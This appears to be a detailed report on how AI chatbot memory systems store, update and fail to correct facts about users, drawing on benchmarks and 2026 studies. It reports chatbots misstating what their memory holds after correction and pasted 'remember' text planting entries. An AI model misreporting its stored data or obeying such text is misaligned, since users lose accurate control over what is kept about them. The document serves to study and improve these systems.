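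The thirty abstention questions are only 6% of the test, so a system that never abstains can still score 94%. They are also too few to measure abstention precisely. A score of 80% on them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. HaluMem has 828 questions about things the user never mentioned, and *Route to Remember* (2026) gives this category as one of its reasons for using HaluMem as its main benchmark.

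Some published scores exclude abstention questions. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reports its own results on all 500 LongMemEval questions separately from published results that leave these out. LoCoMo, another widely used benchmark, includes adversarial questions whose answers aren't in the conversation, but researchers often drop them. *MemGuard* (2026) notes that accuracy on these adversarial questions is not available for existing systems.

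These questions are also hard to mark. In LoCoMo, each one comes with a specific wrong answer that sounds right. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) hides that answer from the judge, because a judge that sees it tends to treat it as correct and pass any reply that repeats it. Lenient judging affects ordinary questions too. Spencer cites an audit of LoCoMo by Penfield Labs, which found errors in 6.4% of the answer key and found that a judge accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

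Spencer's own benchmark shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to how readily a system abstains. A program writes a timeline of facts for each fictional user before a language model writes the chats and emails, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text. The most accurate memory system abstained 8 times in 972 answers. When it was wrong, it gave a specific false answer 94% of the time, compared with 63% for the least accurate system. It made so few mistakes that it still gave the fewest false answers overall, but users would usually have had no warning of those mistakes. The study covers six fictional users, and Spencer has released the winning design as software, so an independent replication would be useful.

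### LongMemEval scores and newer tests

The clearest independent results are from November 2026, when Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, in *HEAMS*, tested several memory systems on all 500 LongMemEval questions with the same answering model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Their own prototype, MilaMem, scored highest at 73.2%, followed by HippoRAG 2 at 71.2% and Mem0 at 71.0%. Only 11 questions separated first from third, and each system had only one run, so the order could easily change. The same model with no memory scored 6.8%, close to the 6% a system would get by declining every question.

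Developers report much higher scores. In *State of AI Agent Memory 2026*, Mem0 reports 94.4 for its own product, 23 points above the independent result, and acknowledges that independent results can differ widely. Differences in setup probably explain part of the gap. Mem0 reports using about 6,900 tokens (word fragments) per question, whereas the answering model used about 1,800 in the test by Goel and colleagues, so Mem0 may have given the model more stored material. Among research systems, *LycheeMemory V2* reports 92.2%. Scores from the same test run are better for comparing products, because the setup can affect a score more than the choice of product does.

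A system loses the same point for answering "I don't know" as for giving a false answer, so none of these percentages measures how often it tells users something untrue about themselves.

Goel and colleagues also created a test closer to what a worried user might do, which is to ask the chatbot what its memory holds on some topic. The judge checks whether the answer is complete, gives the source of each memory and whether it is still current, and avoids invented or unrelated details. In some cases the memory holds nothing on the topic, and the chatbot should say so. Across 320 scenarios, the best score was 84%, from a setup with no selective memory that placed the stored conversations in the context window, up to a limit. The other systems scored between 66% and 83%. The test gives partial credit and counts omissions as well as inventions, so a score of 84% doesn't mean that 16% of the answers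 contained something false. Still, the scores show that users can't rely on asking a chatbot what it remembers in place of reading the stored entries.

The same study ran STALE, a benchmark that checks whether a system detects when a fact about the user has changed. Some of its questions wrongly assume the old fact still holds. The setup that kept the conversations in the context window passed 70% of the checks, and the dedicated memory systems passed between 36% and 57%.

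Results for consumer chatbots are much scarcer. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people type short histories into ChatGPT and Coze, a rival with a similar memory feature, and then ask 97 LongMemEval questions. ChatGPT got 58% right with GPT-4o and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini, while Coze got 25% to 33%. GPT-4o got 92% when it could read the whole history at once, so most of ChatGPT's errors came from its memory, which tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on. OpenAI has since replaced that memory system, and the more recent figures that Neowin reported come from OpenAI's internal tests.

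*LongMemEval-V2*, the successor to LongMemEval, tests what software agents learn from working on websites. It doesn't cover facts about a user, so it won't fill the gap.

### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate matters once a system has stored many entries. If each entry has a probability $p$ of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that a store of $n$ entries holds at least one false entry is

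$1 - (1 - p)^n$

If the probability $p$ that an entry is false is 2%, a store of 200 entries will contain four false ones on average and has a 98% chance of containing at least one, since $1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$. A reply that draws on five entries has about a 10% chance of using at least one false entry, since $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$.

The 2% is an assumption, half the 4% from the study by Dash and colleagues. The true rate could be lower, since an entry rated unsupported may still be true. It could also be higher, because an entry that accurately records what the user said may have become outdated since. The results for other rates are:

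| Share of entries that are false | Chance that a store of 200 holds at least one | Chance that a reply using five entries uses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | 2% |
| 2% | 98% | 10% |
| 4% | Over 99.9% | 18% |

The chance that a user's memory store contains a false entry also depends on its size. Of the 80 people in the ChatGPT study, 65 had saved entries, averaging about 32 each. If 2% of entries are false, a store of 32 has a 48% chance of containing at least one that is false.

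Real errors are correlated. A system that has wrongly stored that a parent plays golf may then add a favourite course and an interest in golf holidays. The expected number of false entries stays the same, but fewer users have any, and those who do tend to have several.

Retrieval also depends on the request. A system will retrieve a false job title for nearly every cover letter but almost never for a recipe, so the 10% is an average over very different requests. The figure applies only to systems that select a few entries for each reply. If the software adds the whole profile to every conversation, any false entry is always in the model's input, whether or not the model uses it.

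## Checking a fact before it is stored

A false entry can resurface in any later conversation, so it makes sense to test a statement before saving it. Suppose a user writes, "Mum's staying with us next week and she's diabetic. Can you suggest five dinners?" The chatbot offers recipes and adds that they all suit "your diabetes". The user ignores the slip, picks a lentil curry and replies, "If I had it too, I'd eat like this every night." Without a check, the system could store "User has diabetes".

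The procedure below would catch the mistake. It combines checks that researchers have mostly tested one at a time.

1. Separate what the user said from what the chatbot said.
2. Find the user's words that support the statement.
3. Test whether those words support all of it.
4. Label the statement as stated, inferred, hypothetical, role-played or about another person.
5. Compare it with existing entries.
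6. Ask the user if it is sensitive or consequential.
7. Store it with its provenance, date and confidence.

### Who said it

The chatbot's mistaken reference to "your diabetes" is the only evidence that the user has diabetes. The user continued the conversation without correcting it, but that doesn't mean they agreed. If the system accepts only the user's words as evidence, it won't store the claim.

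Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested how often models fail to preserve a claim's source when they write memories. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim, and in the other, the same claim came only from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's suggestion. Seven models wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some memories gave claims from other sources more authority than the source allowed, for instance by recording them as facts about the user or as the user's decisions.

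On average this happened to 18% of such claims. The models omitted another 74%, which hid much of the problem. When the researchers marked the claims so that the models would keep them, the error rate rose to 56%. Adding an instruction to preserve who made each claim, any uncertainty about it and any endorsement by the user cut the rate to 10%, and the models still kept 99% of the claims that users had made themselves.

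Such an instruction needs no extra model call. But a system that ignores the chatbot's messages will miss facts. If the chatbot asks whether the user's mother is diabetic and the user answers "yes", the system can't interpret the answer without the question. The system should therefore read the chatbot's messages for context and still require the user's own words as support. Pasted text needs separate treatment, because a pasted email is part of the user's message even if someone else wrote it.

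### Whether the words support the statement

The system now looks for the user's words behind "User has diabetes" and finds "she's diabetic" and "If I had it too". A loose check might stop there. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), for example, a model checks facts before they are written back to memory and keeps only those that are specific, relevant and "based on concrete conversation content". The false entry might pass such a check because this conversation is about diabetes.

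A stricter test breaks the statement into everything it asserts. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, count a memory $m$ as supported by evidence $E$ only if the evidence supports every part:

$Y(m, E) = \mathbf{1}[\,\forall o \in O(m):\ E \text{ supports } o\,]$

where $O(m)$ is the set of claims, relations and qualifications in $m$, and $Y$ is 1 if the memory passes and 0 if it fails. "User has diabetes" asserts that someone has diabetes and that this person is the user. The conversation supports the first part but not the second, so $Y = 0$. The system can then propose "The user's mother has diabetes", which passes.

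Models often get this test wrong. Liu and Zhao took 391 entries that memory systems had written from two sets of test conversations. The history supported 313 of them and failed to support the other 78. Three models then decided which entries to admit. At first they saw only the passages that the memory system had cited. In the second setting they also saw up to 12 passages from elsewhere in the earlier history, and in the third they had to check each part of the statement as well. Each cell gives the share of unsupported entries the model let through, followed by the share of valid entries it kept:

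| Checking model | Cited passages only | Wider history | Wider history, each part checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85% / 90% | 81% / 90% | 77% / 91% |
| Gemma | 67% / 84% | 77% / 97% | 59% / 94% |
| Llama | 83% / 95% | 90% / 97% | 88% / 97% |

Without any check, 20% of the stored entries would be unsupported. Filtering with Gemma, as in the last column, would lower that to about 14% but would also discard 19 valid entries. None of the three is a frontier model, and a stronger one may do better.

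The wider search helps because memory systems often cite too little. Nearly half of the entries lacked sufficient support in their own citations, and the extra passages supplied the missing support for about 60% of those. But a longer history also contains more plausible details that a model can wrongly combine. In one test conversation, a user named Sharon Brown hoped to found a sports academy and had a supportive social network. The memory system wrote that she was already building the academy and that her network supported the effort.

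More detailed checking can make models reject valid entries. When Liu and Zhao made the models verify four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%. Qwen's barely changed.

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that requires exact values, such as dates, amounts and names, to match the source text. Ordinary code can make that comparison. This check would catch a changed date of diagnosis, but not a diagnosis assigned to the wrong person.

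Checking facts with a model adds at least one model call for each batch of candidate facts. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory system for personal assistants, reports that each call takes 2.6 seconds with the model's reasoning switched off and 9.3 seconds with it on. The user doesn't have to wait for the check, because it can run after the chatbot has replied.

Wrongly rejecting a true fact can also lead to bad answers. In Liu and Zhao's tests, on questions that needed a valid memory, removing it made later answers fail at least as often as distorting it did. But a chatbot can ask the user for a missing fact, whereas it may state a false one with confidence.

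### What kind of statement it is

"The user's mother has diabetes" is a stated fact about another person. The remark "If I had it too" is hypothetical. It implies that the user doesn't have diabetes, but the system has no need to store that inference, and people can have diabetes without knowing it. The same illness could appear in a conversation in several ways:

| Label | What the user writes | What the system could store |
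|---|---|---|
| Stated | "I was diagnosed with diabetes in May" | The user reports a diagnosis in May |
| Inferred | Several requests for low-sugar recipes | At most a guess, marked as one |
| Hypothetical | "If I had it too, I'd eat like this every night" | Nothing about the user's health |
| Role-played | "Play a doctor. I'm your diabetic patient" | Nothing about the user's health |
| About another person | "Mum's staying with us next week and she's diabetic" | An entry about the user's mother |

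Models easily turn a remark into a lasting trait. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) added a passing remark to an everyday chat, such as one about organising a garage, and had five models write notes for later use. The notes mentioned the remark's themes (anxiety, numbers or forms) in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% when the remark was left out. *MemGuard* lists stored inferences that go far beyond the user's words as a separate type of error and gives "User has anxiety disorder" as an example.

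Yang and colleagues tested Reglos on 5,000 questions about users' preferences, and the hardest were the 522 about someone else's preference. Reglos labels each fact as the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said, but the label alone doesn't show who the fact is about.

Recording that person separately also helps when the system later searches its memory. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put ten conversations, some with speakers who shared a name, into one store. For questions about those speakers, 54% of prompts contained a fact from someone else's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner reduced this to 30% without losing relevant facts.

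Labels can be wrong, and a strict rule can discard useful information. For example, a novelist may want the chatbot to remember that a character is diabetic. The system could store that as a fact about the novel, as long as it keeps the character separate from the user.

### What existing entries can add

Suppose the store already contains "User looks for low-sugar recipes". The user may have been cooking for the same mother, so the entry isn't independent evidence that the user has diabetes. Liu and Zhao don't count earlier memories as evidence for new ones drawn from the same history.

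Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories may also shape new ones. They found that ChatGPT's memory entries shared 63% of their words, on average, with the user's messages in the same conversation. The figure rose to 84% when they added the user's wider history, including earlier memories. However, a longer text would share more words with an entry anyway.

Comparing a candidate fact with stored facts is more useful for finding duplicates and conflicts. In Reglos, one model call classifies each candidate as new, already known, an added detail or a replacement for an older fact. If the call fails, Reglos stores every candidate as new, which may create duplicates but doesn't lose facts. A conflict is a good reason to ask the user, because the older entry could be the false one.

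### When to ask the user

The diabetes entry contains health information about someone who isn't part of the conversation. Before saving it, the chatbot could ask, "Shall I remember that your mother has diabetes, for future recipes?" The question needs to include the exact statement to be stored, so that the user can spot an error the earlier checks missed, such as a statement that the user has diabetes. "Shall I remember this?" would hide such an error. If the user says no, the chatbot can still use the fact for the current recipes.

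The number of interruptions depends on what counts as sensitive. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the 2,050 ChatGPT entries and found that 7% contained data in the special categories of European data protection law, which include health and religion. Asking about each of these entries would mean an average of about two questions for each of the 65 people who had entries. Asking about every entry with personal data, 28% of the total, would mean about nine each. Newer systems that save more would have to ask more often.

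There is little direct evidence that confirmation works. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) tested human review of memories that software agents draw from records of their work, not facts about users. On 35 test candidates, sending risky ones to review lowered the rate of false entries from 40% to 11%, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped and reviewers had to check many more candidates.

Users also want different kinds of control. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of AI companions wanted the chatbot to ask before using a memory, while another preferred being able to mark stored information as wrong or outdated. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends showing users their own statements separately from the system's interpretations. These are reasons to design a confirmation step, which for now is only a proposal, but they don't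 show that it would reduce false entries about users.

Users would be asked fewer questions if they could set a standing rule. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases from 146 people who had wanted a chatbot to forget something. They used the cases to define 15 categories, such as health and finances, and built FENCE, a system that lets users choose which categories to protect. FENCE keeps any conversation that touches on a protected category out of memory unless the user makes an exception.

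Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory settings. Twelve found its handling of memory easier to understand, and the median trust rating rose from 3 to 4. The drop in mental effort was not statistically significant. With the ordinary settings, only three people found the page for managing memories, and seven told the chatbot to forget.

FENCE can block too much. The best model in the researchers' classification test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94% of the protected categories in a set of messages, but about a third of the categories it flagged were wrong. Even a correct flag excludes the whole conversation, so in the diabetes example, a health rule would also discard the fact that the user likes lentil curry.

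### Automatic saving or saving on request

A chatbot that saves facts only on request avoids most unwanted entries, but it also loses most of what it would otherwise remember, since users rarely ask it to remember something. It can also garble what they do ask it to save.

*Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adds a fact to the user's profile only if the user asks it to or clearly presents the fact as something lasting about themselves. A model scores whether either condition is met, and the score must reach 0.8 for the fact to be stored. "I usually spend forty dollars" qualifies, but "Only sixty tonight" does not, because it applies only to the current task. Under this rule, the assistant would not store "User has diabetes", because the user never said so. It would store the true fact about the mother only if the user asked it to.

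Any strict rule for storing facts will miss some that users mention in passing. Chen and colleagues similarly found that systems that resisted false memories well tended to recall less. A reasonable default is to save ordinary stated facts automatically, since an error about something like a favourite colour does little harm. The chatbot would ask about sensitive or consequential facts, such as an allergy, where an error could affect every recipe it suggests.

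### What to keep with the entry

If the user agrees, the system could store the following record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| **Statement** | The user's mother has diabetes |
| **Person concerned** | The user's mother |
| **Source** | The user |
| **Supporting words** | "Mum's staying with us next week and she's diabetic" |
| **Date said** | 3 December 2026 |
| **Label** | Stated, about another person |
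| **Confidence** | The user confirmed the statement; no other source |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI systems do, recommends a similar list, plus a record of how the system transformed the original text and of later changes to the entry.

Separate, labelled fields preserve a claim's uncertainty or source better than a remark in brackets. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in both forms and had two models compress them under tight word limits. With labelled fields, the uncertainty or source survived 30% of the time on the first model and 56% on the second, compared with 14% and 41% for brackets. Lengthening the remark didn't help. Even the fields often disappeared, so it is safer to keep them in a part of the database that no model rewrites.

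The system that uses the memory also has to follow the labels. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models stored claims that the user had never authorised. The models acted on them in 50% of cases when the entry didn't show the source, and in 41% when its wording indicated it. A separate label showing what the claim could authorise cut the rate to 6%. In a test of the full process, with labels assigned by a model, unauthorised actions fell from 17% to none in 350 cases. The system completed 40% of the legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

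A vague warning is less reliable. In tests for Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), models repeated a wrong stored value in 50% to 100% of cases when the memory presented it as fact. When the memory marked the value as unverified, they repeated it in 0% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

### Quotations or summaries

A summary may drop the doubts and conditions that a quotation of the user would preserve. Kwon gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a hedged remark about a colleague's promotion. Both rewrote it as plain fact every time, while a store that kept messages verbatim never did. In another test, the colleague's access rights had changed but the stored conversations contained no correction. A model wrongly granted 69% of access requests when it relied on Mem0's entries and 75% when it relied on LangMem's. This test used only four conversations, with four requests each.

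Repeated summarising introduces more errors. Liu and Zhao followed entries through several rounds of rewriting. At extraction, 7% to 8% of entries misstated when something happened. By the fourth round, 70% of Gemma's entries and 91% of Qwen's did.

Keeping the original messages can also improve answers. When Yang and colleagues tested memory systems on LongMemEval with the same answering model, a simple search of the raw conversations scored 79%, compared with 66% for Mem0 and 73% for MemOS. Reglos, which stores short facts and can also retrieve the original messages, scored 84%.

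But a quotation can be hard to understand on its own. "She's diabetic" doesn't show who is diabetic, so the record above needs the full sentence, which also shows when the mother is visiting. *DyadMem* (2026) gives rules for writing memories that make sense without the conversation. The rules require replacing unclear references, keeping the conditions attached to advice, and distinguishing what someone plans from what they have done.

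The best compromise is a short statement tied to a short quotation. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which only claims linked to quoted passages can serve as facts. The system scored 48% on a 400-question test, compared with 41% for the next best. The test measured answer quality, so it doesn't show how many false entries the links prevented.

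Storing quotations also means storing more personal data. Joshi notes that this evidence may be sensitive and that users must be able to delete it. A system could instead store a link to the original message, but the entry would lose its evidence if the user deleted the conversation.

### Support is not proof

These checks can establish that the user said something, but not that it is true. Joshi makes the same point about Eywa, which can trace a false or sarcastic remark to its source but can't verify it. In the diabetes example, the user may have misunderstood their mother's diagnosis, and asking them to confirm it wouldn't reveal the mistake because they would only repeat it. It is therefore more accurate to store "The user says their mother has diabetes" than "The user's mother has diabetes."

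An independent source can help. When Kwon let three models check a false memory against a correct staff directory, none of them wrongly granted access. But no such directory exists for most facts about a user's private life.

A chatbot's memory can preserve a falsehood that someone actually said. In early work at Macquarie University, *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied BlenderBot 2, an open-source Facebook chatbot that remembered personal details. It stored 114 of 150 false statements about the world when they came with a personal fact, and could later repeat them as true. Checking that the conversation supported each entry would not have excluded these statements, because they appeared in it. A rule that admits only facts about the user would have excluded them, but it wouldn't stop a false statement about the user. Text from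 outside the conversation can also add false entries to memory, so a system should not treat such text as the user's own words.

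## Keeping stored facts current and making corrections last

A memory entry can be accurate when stored and false a year later, because people change jobs, get divorced and recover from illnesses. Users rarely tell a chatbot about such changes directly. More often they reveal them in passing, as when someone who used to ask about trains to the office asks about a desk for the spare bedroom. *STALE* (2026), the benchmark that Goel and colleagues ran, focuses on unannounced changes like this.

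One change can make several entries false. If a user works at a hospital across town, a system may conclude that they commute by train and then note that they want podcasts for the journey. *PACMI* (2026) tests chains like this, in which a second memory depends on the first and a third depends on the second. If the user changes jobs and the system updates only the employer, the entries about the train and the podcasts stay in memory.

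Systems also miss changes that users state plainly. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the chatbot recalls that the user's health has improved to "Good". The user replies that it has worsened to "Poor", but the memory system stores the improvement.

### How Mem0 handles a new job

Suppose the nurse from the earlier example has an entry that reads "ward manager at Northfield Hospital, leads a team of thirty". On 10 September the nurse writes, "I started as a research nurse at Riverside on the 1st. Can you help me plan my commute?"

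Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe how their system would process this message. A model reads it with the chatbot's reply, a summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, and extracts the new facts, here "research nurse at Riverside". The software then finds the ten stored entries closest in meaning to each new fact. The model sees these entries and chooses one of four operations:

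| Operation | When the model should choose it | Effect on the nurse's record |
|---|---|---|
| **ADD** | No stored entry is similar | Memory now holds both jobs |
| **UPDATE** | The new fact adds to an existing entry | The new job replaces the old one only if it contains more information |
| **DELETE** | The new fact contradicts an existing entry | The old job disappears, and the new one is not added |
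| **NOOP** | Nothing needs to change | The old job stays |

A new job contradicts the old entry, so the operation under these rules would be DELETE. In the paper's pseudocode, DELETE only removes the old job, so the chatbot has no job on record for the nurse until a later message mentions one. The actual software may add the new job in another step, but even if it doesn't, leaving the job blank is safer than keeping a false one.

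UPDATE could do more harm. The old entry includes the size of the nurse's team, so the system may rate it as more informative than the new one and keep it. The search can also fail. If the nurse has dozens of entries about hospitals and the old job isn't among the ten given to the model, the model can't detect the contradiction and will probably choose ADD.

### How Zep handles the same change

Zep keeps its facts in a *knowledge graph*, a network in which people, places and organisations are points and facts are the links between them. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a process that would treat the nurse's message as follows:

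1. Zep saves the whole message with its date.
2. A model identifies the nurse and Riverside, and checks whether the graph already contains them.
3. The model links the two with the fact "works at Riverside as a research nurse".
4. It works out from the message that this became true on 1 September.
5. It compares the new fact with related ones, finds the conflict with the Northfield job, and ends the old fact on the date the new one began.

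The last step sets

$t_{\text{invalid}}(\text{old fact}) = t_{\text{valid}}(\text{new fact})$

where $t_{\text{valid}}$ is when a fact became true and $t_{\text{invalid}}$ is when it stopped being true. Two more timestamps record when Zep added a fact and when it retired it. The graph can therefore show that the nurse changed jobs on 1 September and that Zep found out on the 10th. The Northfield job remains in the graph with its dates, so the chatbot can still say where the nurse worked in spring.

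The dates can be wrong when a message doesn't say when a change happened. If the nurse writes "I'm a research nurse now" in November, Zep's instructions tell the model to use the date of the message, so the graph will show the nurse at Northfield until November, even if the nurse changed jobs earlier. The model may also misjudge whether two facts conflict. Because many nurses have two jobs, it might leave both as current after the nurse has left Northfield, or end the Northfield job when the nurse has only taken weekend shifts at Riverside.

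Outdated facts can also reach the chatbot after Zep has marked them invalid. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found that the default search in Graphiti, the software behind Zep's graph, ignores these marks. The answering model then has to read the dates correctly to tell which facts are current. In Rasmussen and colleagues' own tests on LongMemEval questions about updated facts, GPT-4o scored 83% with Zep and 78% with the full history. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 74% with Zep and 77% with the full history, and the researchers suggest that less capable models need more help with the dates.

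### Overwriting or keeping dated versions

Mem0's basic design replaces or removes old entries, and its graph version marks old facts as invalid. Zep keeps old entries with dates. Murshed compared replacing or removing old entries with keeping them, using 468 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the store kept every version, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated one first 53% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 93% of the time, but the old version remained in the results.

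Older versions of a fact left in a store can make a model's answers less accurate. In one comparison, two stores returned the same top result for every question, but only one also returned older versions. When the results had no dates, the two models that read them were 30 and 66 percentage points less accurate with the older versions included.

Overwriting avoids this if the system can detect that two statements are about the same fact. One common method treats statements as versions of the same fact if their wording is similar enough. It put the current version first 86% of the time when every statement used the person's or organisation's full name, but only 51% of the time when later statements used short forms. People often use short forms when talking about their own lives, such as "work" or "the new place".

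Giving each fact a fixed label, such as "user's employer", makes matching easier. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, a store with such labels put outdated values into none of 1,200 prompts, while the same store without labels put them into 70%. The test deliberately changed most of its facts, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary use.

If a system overwrites old entries, a mistaken update destroys the true one. Keeping the old entries makes the mistake reversible but stores more personal data. In Murshed's test, the store that kept everything held 995 statements, and the stores that overwrote held about half as many. For a real user, the extra entries might include a former name, an ex-partner or an old diagnosis. A user who asks a chatbot to forget an ex-husband may not realise that the system has kept the record of the marriage and only added an end date.

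A sensible compromise is to search only current facts by default and keep older versions separately for a limited time. The chatbot could consult them when the user asks about the past, and the user could delete them outright. ChatGPT similarly keeps a version history of saved memories on some plans. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

An end date is also the wrong way to correct a claim that was never true. Suppose a system stored "User has diabetes" on 3 December, and the user corrects it on the 10th. Under Zep's rule, the record will show that the user had diabetes for a week. The system needs a separate way to mark an entry as false from the start.

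### An attempt to take back a false fact

In 2026 a writer for the technology site MakeUseOf tested how hard it is to take back a false fact. While discussing a trip with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the writer falsely mentioned in passing that their favourite author was Carley Fortune. All three chatbots repeated the claim in new chats.

The writer then told each chatbot once that this was wrong. Gemini got it right in a later chat, but ChatGPT and Claude named Fortune again and stopped only after blunter, repeated corrections. Claude now had a stored entry that Fortune was *not* the writer's favourite author. ChatGPT said in a chat that it had no favourite author on file, but its memory summary still listed Fortune.

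When the writer deleted the chats about Fortune, ChatGPT went back to the false answer. Those chats included the corrections, so deleting them probably left ChatGPT with only the uncorrected summary. The summary changed only after several explicit corrections in separate chats. Gemini had no entry for the writer to inspect, but it stopped naming Fortune after the writer deleted the relevant chats.

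This was one person testing one harmless fact, and chatbots' answers vary by chance. The writer also chose not to edit the memory summaries directly, though doing so might have been quicker. But chance doesn't explain why the writer could still read the false statement in ChatGPT's summary after ChatGPT had stopped repeating it.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) studied deletion more systematically in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. In June and July 2026 the researchers gave the chatbots personal details of two invented people, unusual enough that a model would be unlikely to guess them. Deleting all memory and chats greatly reduced what the chatbots disclosed, but all five still revealed some details, including some about health and self-harm.

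On average, users could see about 20% fewer details in memory than the chatbots had stored. The audit tested deletion of details the user had supplied, not correction of false ones, but a false claim could remain in the same places.

### Where the old claim survives

If the false diabetes entry has been in ChatGPT for several months, the claim may also be in the memory summary, old chats (including archived ones), a meal plan saved as a file, and a connected email account. OpenAI tells users to remove unwanted information from each of these places separately.

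Any remaining copy of a stored fact can restore the deleted ones. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the user's history. Disconnecting an email account prevents future access but doesn't delete chats that have already used its contents.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the chatbot less likely to bring up a fact, but leaves the source in place. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) compared telling a model to forget something with excluding the stored data from its memory. The model disclosed fewer deleted answers when the data was excluded. Even then, a test could detect traces of the deleted exchange, possibly because it had influenced what the model stored afterwards.

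Deleted information often survives in summaries. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model a memory containing a secret code, along with a summary that repeated it. After they deleted the original record, the model still gave the code in about two thirds of cases. It never did so in matched tests where the memory had not contained the code. Zep has a related weakness: its summaries of related people and organisations gradually diverge from the graph until the system rebuilds them.

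The chatbot's own answers can add more copies of the error, as with the nurse's cover letter. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that entries derived from an old answer can push a verified correction out of the search results. This continued after the researchers stopped the system from saving anything new.

A system may also infer the claim again from indirect evidence. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations, where some messages stated each secret and others only hinted at it. They then deleted the messages that stated the secrets from a store that kept every message word for word. The system's accuracy on questions about the secrets fell from 91% to 95% before the deletion to 57% to 60% after it. The same models answered 96% to 99% of the questions correctly when given all the remaining clues directly. These secrets were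 true, but a mistaken guess can return the same way. If a dozen requests for low-sugar recipes led the system to conclude that the user has diabetes, they may lead it to the same conclusion again.

### Making a correction last

A system that receives the message "I don't have diabetes, my mother does" should do more than edit one entry. The research above suggests this procedure:

1. Establish whether the claim was never true or has stopped being true.
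2. Trace every copy, including conclusions that depend on the claim.
3. Correct or remove the copies, and exclude the original error from future extraction.
4. Rebuild affected summaries from the remaining sources.
5. Record that the user rejected the claim.
6. Test the result with differently worded questions.

To trace copies, a system must be able to go from an entry to its source and from a source to everything derived from it. Zep keeps such links between messages and facts. When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary linked to the deleted record, the model no longer recovered any codes. Their system had a complete record of what came from where, and its summaries were simple copies of the original text. A real product, where models rewrite summaries many times, would probably miss some copies.

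Rebuilding a summary is safer than asking a model to edit it, because an edit can correct one statement and leave a related one unchanged. *KEEPER* (2026) shows this in notes a software agent kept during a task. One update fixed a wrong location but kept a false claim about what was in a pot, and the location later became wrong again.

The record of the rejection prevents the next extraction run from treating the old claim as new. It could read "The user said on 10 December that they do not have diabetes". Claude's note that Fortune was not the writer's favourite author served the same purpose. Like other provenance, this record needs protection from rewriting, because a rewrite that dropped the word "not" would restore the false claim.

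If a claim is sensitive, the user may not want even a denial of it stored. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stores a coded fingerprint of the deleted text and blocks any new entry that matches it. Nobody can read the claim from the fingerprint. But the filter matches only the exact wording, so it could block "User has diabetes" and still let "User is diabetic" through. It also doesn't remove copies already in memory.

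One direct question is a weak test, because a chatbot may not retrieve a claim that is still in its memory. *PACMI* uses three kinds of question that would work well for the nurse's change of job. "Where do I work?" tests the current fact, "What should I raise at the ward managers' meeting?" assumes the nurse still has the old job, and "Where was I working in spring?" tests the history. The test should also cover related facts that are still true, such as the nurse's qualifications, in case the correction removed too much.

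A ChatGPT user can do much of this by hand. The user should first correct the summary or saved entry and check that it has changed. They should delete the chats containing the false claim only after that, because in the MakeUseOf test the chats also held the correction. They can then turn to files and connected apps. OpenAI warns that changes can take time to spread, so it is worth testing again a few days later.

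A temporary chat is again a good place to test, this time with personalisation switched on so that the model can use existing memories. The questions shouldn't mention the false claim, since the model may just repeat it from the question. For example, "Suggest a week of dinners for me" is a better test than "Do I have diabetes?"

### When the correction is wrong

A system that accepts every correction will also accept mistaken ones. If the nurse jokes after a bad shift, "I'm officially unemployed", such a system may delete the record of a job the nurse still has. Zep always gives priority to newer information when facts conflict, so it has little protection against this beyond the model's ability to recognise a joke.

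The new information may not come from the user. If the nurse pastes in a colleague's email that says "please remember that I've left Northfield" to get help with a reply, the chatbot could record that the nurse has left. Jarin and colleagues found that pasted text with cues such as "remember" led Copilot to store 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied two personal assistants, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, that saved users' claims in their notes and relied on them in later tasks. Corrections aimed at the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two messages asking for the notes to be edited reduced failures in later tasks from 35% to 30% in one assistant and from 37% to 31% in the other, although about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. In a separate test, one strong instruction not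 to save the claim worked as well as two such messages sent afterwards.

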